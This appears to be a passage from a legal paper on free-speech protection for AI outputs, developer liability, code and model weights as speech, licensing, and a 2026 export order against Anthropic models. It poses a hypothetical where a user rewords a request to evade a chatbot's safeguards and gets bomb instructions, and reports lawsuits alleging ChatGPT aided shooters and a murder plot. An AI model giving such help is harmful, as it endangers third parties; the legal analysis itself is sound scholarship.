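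Such a rule would do badly under the tests for protected speech. Salib accepts that a ban on the very worst outputs, such as instructions for making VX, might survive strict scrutiny. A rule that also covers rat poison restricts far more, so a court could easily find that it was not the least restrictive means. The *Brandenburg* test would be even harder to meet. The government would have to prove that someone intended to produce lawless action, but developers usually try to prevent these outputs. It would also have to prove that the harm was likely and imminent, but a safety rule has to apply before a model is released, when no user has asked for anything.

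Salib is persuasive about strict scrutiny but overstates the importance of *Brandenburg*. In *Rice* and *Al-Timimi*, the Fourth Circuit did not require imminence for speech that helps people commit crimes. A legislature could also reduce the buffer-zone problem by treating the rat poison answer as a failed test rather than an offense. The developer would have to repair the safeguards, but the law would not ban the answer itself. A court might still see this as indirect pressure on speech, though it is less restrictive than a ban.

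First Amendment protection also does not rule out liability. A private person can win a defamation suit by proving negligence. Even Barthold accepts that some plaintiffs might overcome a First Amendment defense by showing that a chatbot actively facilitated a suicide, though he would set a high bar. Sunstein argued in 2023 that the government could fairly easily regulate AI outputs in categories of speech that already receive little protection.

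Salib replies that those categories usually require proof of the speaker's state of mind. A threat, for example, is punishable only if the speaker was at least reckless about whether it would be taken as a threat. A developer rarely has any state of mind about a particular answer. This makes it very hard to punish developers for individual outputs, though less so when the developer has learned something about the user.

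### One request under three tests

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to bomb his former workplace and asks how to build the device. The model would normally refuse, but he rewords the request to get around its safeguards, and it gives him useful instructions. The table covers the case where a court does not treat the output as immune from liability.

| | Incitement | Aiding and abetting | Statute requiring knowledge of the user's purpose |
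|---|---|---|---|
| The user | No. He urged nobody to act. | Unnecessary. He is the main offender if he attempts the bombing. | No. He received instructions and taught nobody. |
| A developer who knew nothing | No. It did not aim at a crime. | No. It did not intend to help. | No. It did not know his plan. |
| A developer who had received a warning | No. Knowing about a danger is not aiming at it. | Probably not, unless it wanted the crime to happen. | Possibly, if it knew his plan before the chatbot answered. |

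The user's case is the easy one because prosecutors don't need to show that the chatbot's answer was unprotected. They can charge him with attempting the bombing once he has gone far enough toward carrying it out, and the First Amendment does not protect building a bomb to kill people.

A developer who knew nothing escapes liability under all three tests. An AI company is unlikely to admit, as Paladin did, that it intended to help criminals. A message that no employee has read is weak evidence of knowledge, though a prosecutor might argue that the company "knew" the man's plan because he had typed it into the company's system. That argument would be stronger if the company had deliberately avoided learning of such plans, for example by turning off its monitoring.

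In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. State authorities disclosed that ChatGPT had given him information about when and where he would find the most victims, as Martin (2026) reported in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

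OpenAI also told NBC that the answers were factual, drew on widely available online information and did not encourage crime. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that someone who asks what would follow a campus shooting could be afraid of one. That is a good reason not to infer a plan from one question. OpenAI's claim about public information is less convincing when a chatbot combines scattered facts into advice for one person. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT wrote a "personalized plan" to help a woman murder her husband.

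If the developer had received a warning, the result depends on what the warning contained. If an employee read the man's message about the bombing and left his account open, and the chatbot later answered him, the case would be close to *Arthur*, in which the teacher knew what the student said he would do. A general warning that jailbreaks exist would not be enough, because the federal explosives statute requires knowledge of a particular person's intent. Aiding and abetting is harder to prove, because a company can carelessly keep a dangerous customer without wanting anyone to die.

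The suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, resemble this version. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, six of them at a school. OpenAI had already banned Van Rootselaar's account, but the shooter opened a second one, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs allege negligence and aiding and abetting.

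*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (from the technology site IT之家, 2026) cites press reports that OpenAI staff had discussed calling the police and that ChatGPT had explained how to make a 3D-printed gun. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively and that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times. The explosives statute would not normally cover instructions for an ordinary gun. Even under a broader statute, the plaintiffs would need to show that OpenAI knew of a plan, not just that it found the conversations alarming enough to ban the account.

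The developer's two main defenses, that the output is protected speech and that the company is not responsible for it, also undermine each other. The company has a stronger free-speech claim if the output is its own editorial product, but it is then harder to deny responsibility for the content. Arguing that nobody at the company is speaking helps rebut the claim that the company taught anyone anything, but it weakens the free-speech defense.

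### A general duty to build safeguards

Incitement, complicity and the explosives statute all require proof of what someone intended or knew. A legislature could instead require developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from helping with weapons. The developer who knew nothing about the bomber could then be liable if a court found its testing and safeguards inadequate. A warning would be evidence that it should have done more. The bomber's liability would not change.

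If intent and knowledge were no longer at issue, the First Amendment would become the developer's main defense. Barthold argues that when a product consists of speech, a duty of care is a "duty to censor." *Smith* supports him, although it concerned liability regardless of fault, which is harsher than a duty to be reasonably careful. *Rice* does too, since the court accepted that the First Amendment might bar a suit based only on a publisher's ability to foresee misuse. If courts treat AI developers as publishers, many negligence claims over outputs will probably fail.

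If Salib is right, the duty regulates a tool and faces intermediate scrutiny at most. Preventing bombings is clearly an important interest, so the dispute would be over how much lawful material the safeguards block, such as answers to a chemistry student's questions.

The wording of the duty would also matter. A duty to prevent a model from giving weapon instructions restricts output based on its content, whereas a duty to keep banned users from returning, or to tell the police about credible threats, governs how the company runs its service without restricting what the model may produce. Barthold himself accepts that states can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and data practices.

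The negligence claim over Tumbler Ridge is partly about OpenAI's failure to alert the police, which makes it less vulnerable to a First Amendment defense than a claim about ChatGPT's answers. The plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to alert them. OpenAI denies that it has the special duty of a psychotherapist, who must give a warning when a patient threatens a specific person. It has also argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. If the American court agrees, it could dismiss them without ruling on the speech question.

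Miller (2026) suggested in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle* that these cases could settle whether chatbot conversations are protected. In the Florida State litigation, the widow of a man killed in the attack has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No court appears to have ruled on that question yet in either set of cases.

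Florida's attorney general wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails, Law360 reports in *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. If courts decide that outputs are protected speech, OpenAI could challenge such an order as a prior restraint, because it would apply before a model had answered anyone. Atkinson and colleagues expect developers to raise the same objection to licensing rules.

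## Whether publishing code or model weights is protected speech

Once a company publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can run the model privately, and a skilled user can retrain it to remove its safeguards. When officials propose to restrict such releases, opponents usually cite court decisions from around 2000 about encryption software, which they sum up as "code is speech."

### Bernstein and the encryption program

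As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with its **source code**, the form of a program that people write and read. Federal rules treated encryption software as a military export, so he needed a license even to post the code online. The State Department refused to license either the code or the paper (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

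Bernstein sued and won. The district court compared source code to mathematical and musical notation, and held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It also suggested that object code, the form a machine runs, was protected because it still contained the text of the source program.

In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but on narrower grounds. It held that encryption source code was expressive "as employed by those in the field of cryptography," who used it to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could do once someone converted it into working software. The majority replied that code people write for each other to read does not lose protection because it also has a useful function. It expressed no opinion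 on object code, the version a computer runs, because it had no evidence that anyone used that version expressively. The dissenting judge considered even the source code a "building tool" for encrypting messages.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 opinion, so it binds no court regardless of how the case ended. Accounts of the ending differ. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled and let Bernstein post his work, while Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that the government withdrew the case. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a federal appeals decision about printable guns, writes that the court dropped the rehearing as moot, meaning it no longer had a live dispute to decide. Krause's account is probably the most reliable, since the government had loosened its encryption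 rules in January 2000.

"Code is speech" is therefore too broad. The panel protected one kind of code because of how a particular group of people used it. If all code were speech, a law against distributing ransomware would be a speech restriction. Rozenshtein summarizes the case more modestly, saying that a text can be code and still be speech.

### From encryption to printable guns

The Sixth Circuit came closer to the slogan in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Another professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can use it to exchange ideas about programming, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. It sent the case back to the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

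The law professor Orin Kerr objected that everything expresses information about itself. He wrote that the best way to teach someone how a new padlock works is to hand it over and let them take it apart. Robbing a bank likewise demonstrates how to rob one. If the capacity to teach were enough for coverage, the First Amendment would cover all conduct.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Corley for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, in both source code and object code. The Second Circuit held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech, but that code can be speech when one programmer passes it to another. A federal statute banned distributing tools for defeating copy protection, and the court thought it applied to Corley's program because the program unlocked discs, not because of any information it conveyed to other programmers. The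 court found that the statute passed intermediate scrutiny and upheld the injunction against posting the code.

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, has tested the same reasoning on files for making guns with a 3D printer. It took its files down in 2013 after the State Department warned that posting them might violate export rules, then sued. In 2015 a federal judge in Texas refused to block the rules while the case continued. According to the legal research site Midpage, the judge treated the files as speech but held that the rules passed intermediate scrutiny and were content-neutral because they were aimed at effects on national security. The company lost its appeal, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, according to Certpool's *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*.

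The federal government eventually settled. But New Jersey's attorney general sent the company a cease-and-desist letter in 2018, and the state then made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts.

In February 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously ruled against the company's challenge to the New Jersey law. Writing for the court, Krause adopted Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. She wrote that code can be speech, but someone who invokes the First Amendment has to show that the particular use of code the law burdens communicates ideas. Courts should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys. Krause compared code to aeronautical charts, which contain plenty of information but which courts have treated more like a compass than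 a book.

The ruling leaves open whether gun files are protected. The company's complaint never explained what most of its files contained or how people used them, and the company declined an offer to add those details. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the decision as improving technology companies' chances of protection for their code. The decision did confirm that code can qualify, but a company in the Third Circuit now has to prove that its own code is protected, which it could have assumed under *Junger*.

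Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more." It argues that the Third Circuit has created a split among the appeals courts. The Third Circuit's decision does conflict with *Junger*, but the courts in *Bernstein* and *Corley* also considered how people used the code. New Jersey declined to respond to the petition until the justices asked it to in September, which suggests that at least one of them was interested. The state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and by early December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case.

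### Why model weights may not be speech

**Model weights** are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, which sets out the calculations, they make up the working model. When a user types a prompt into a chatbot, software converts the words into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate probabilities for the next piece of text. The software picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights normally don't change during this process.

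*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) explains that the leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private and sold access to models on their own servers. Developers of "open-weight" models publish their weights.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that publishing weights is generally not speech, because their main use is to make a computer do something and people do not use them to express ideas to each other. He compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean by reading them, and a real model has billions of weights.

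Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that nobody writes model weights, since a training process produces them. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) similarly classify distributing weights as conduct rather than speech.

The claim about readability is the weaker part of this argument because researchers can learn things from weights, though they need a lot of computing power, and their methods may improve. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a scientist who sends weights to colleagues for study might show an expressive use. The argument about function is stronger because it does not depend on the state of the science. People can learn a great deal by taking a model apart, as they can with Kerr's padlock, but that does not make the model a message. A company that releases weights so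 that the public can run a chatbot would find it especially hard to distinguish the weights from the padlock.

### The argument that a language model is pure speech

Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). Paradis first objects that weights are data, not instructions. The instructions are in the software that runs the model. In a language model, the data represent a huge collection of human writing, and people chose that writing and decided how much each part should count, much as an editor compiles an anthology. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis argues that if the writing is speech and selecting it is speech, the result should be too.

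He also doubts that speech has to be readable in its raw form. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the numbers in a digital photograph without a machine, yet the First Amendment covers music and pictures. It protects even instrumental music, which has no literal meaning.

Paradis is right that weights are technically data, but that may not help much in court. Defense Distributed described its gun files as "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, and the Third Circuit still asked what they communicated. The comparison with a CD is also imperfect, because a CD reproduces a particular recording, whereas a language model can produce countless texts that contradict each other, as Paradis acknowledges. His anthology argument works best against a law that punishes a developer for its choice of training material, such as a ban on models trained on criticism of the government. It is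 less persuasive against a law triggered by a model's ability to help design a virus.

Paradis would apply strict scrutiny even to laws based on a model's size. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein think a safety law should face intermediate scrutiny at most. They were defending SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model could not help cause mass casualties or to take precautions that were probably incompatible with publishing its weights. The governor vetoed it in 2024. They argued that the bill would have restricted weights because of what weights do, as the statute in *Corley* restricted a program because it unlocked DVDs.

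That comparison is weaker for language models, because the program in *Corley* decrypted DVDs, whereas the danger from a language model often lies in the text it produces about a particular subject. A court might therefore treat a ban on models that explain how to grow pathogens as content-based. The comparison works better for models that design proteins or break into computers.

### Object code, scientific data and video games

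Object code is the closest comparison for weights, because both are machine-readable and almost nobody reads them directly. But the law on object code is less settled than opponents of protection suggest. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit "declined to grant" object code protection in *Bernstein*, but the court only left the question open. Rozenshtein says courts have avoided repeating the district court's claim that object code is speech, but the court in *Corley* presumed that both source and object code could be speech between programmers.

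Supporters of protection can also compare weights to scientific data such as seismograph readings, which are just as hard to understand at a glance. Few people would want the government to require a license to publish those readings. Rozenshtein answers that scientists publish such data to describe the world, while people mostly download weights to run a model. Paradis assumes that a model trained on Go moves or protein folding would get whatever protection scientific data receive, and he makes his stronger claim only about language models.

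Video games show how a user's interest might protect a file that is not itself speech. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a game merely because its object code is unprotected, since players have a right to the experience the code produces. The same might be true of a model. But he notes that most people use models on a company's servers and don't need the weights. They would therefore still have access if publishing weights were banned, but researchers who want to modify a model and users who want to keep their prompts private would lose the access they need.

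### Why licensing raises a separate question

Even if the government may punish developers for releasing a dangerous model, that does not mean it may require them to get permission first. An official can suppress lawful speech by refusing a license for bad reasons or by never answering the application.

The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before theaters could show them. The Court did not forbid all such systems, but it required three safeguards:

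- The licensor must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review a refusal promptly.
- The government must bear the burden of justifying the refusal.

Suppose Congress required a license to publish the weights of very capable models. Under *Freedman*, the licensing agency might have thirty days to test a model. If it found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon and refused the license, it would have to go to court and prove that the refusal was justified. The developer could not release the model in the meantime, but a judge would have to rule quickly.

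Mark and Scher argue that a model-licensing law could meet these requirements and the further requirement of clear standards for approval. They think a scheme for classifying AI research papers, by contrast, would have to satisfy the much harsher Pentagon Papers standard. They add that the *Freedman* safeguards would be unnecessary for model licensing if courts treat the safety tests as content-neutral. If courts treat the tests as content-based, the government would also have to pass strict scrutiny.

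One argument that the government could restrict the open release of code or model weights relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. But *Holder* involved help given directly to known groups, and an open release goes to everyone.

Their plan also has an internal tension, because they model it partly on drug approval, in which a company must show that its product is safe, while *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. Congress could require developers to hand over test results and still make the agency prove its case in court, but the agency would lose some close cases that a drug regulator would win. Short deadlines are also difficult, because a test can miss a dangerous ability and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people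 have downloaded. Mark and Scher worry that ordinary agency procedures are too slow for AI.

Vagle proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, because courts that later side with Paradis could strike down a law without these protections. The protections would also be useful if Rozenshtein is right, because an agency can abuse a licensing power even over something that is not speech.

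### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two AI models with none of this preparation. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It restored them on July 1.

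The order did not concern the publication of weights, since Anthropic had kept them private and its customers only sent prompts to its servers and received answers. That made the order's basis in export law doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can restrict the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but has traditionally used that word for handing over something like source code. The export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This weakens a reply Commerce might make, that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Giving someone the weights would probably be a release, so the government would have a stronger statutory case against an open-weight developer.

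Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on June 23. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion alleged that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control and emergency powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

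It also argued that the models and their answers were "informational materials." The emergency powers statute bars the president from using it to restrict such materials, an exemption that reflects First Amendment values. A court could accept this argument and protect access to a model without deciding whether anyone was speaking. But Commerce's letter cited the export control statute, which has no identical exemption.

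The episode also weakens Rozenshtein's point that users don't need weights because they can use hosted models. An order to one company cut off that access worldwide in a day, while people who had already downloaded an open-weight model could have kept running it. No judge ruled on any of these arguments, because Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic's models became available again, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms.
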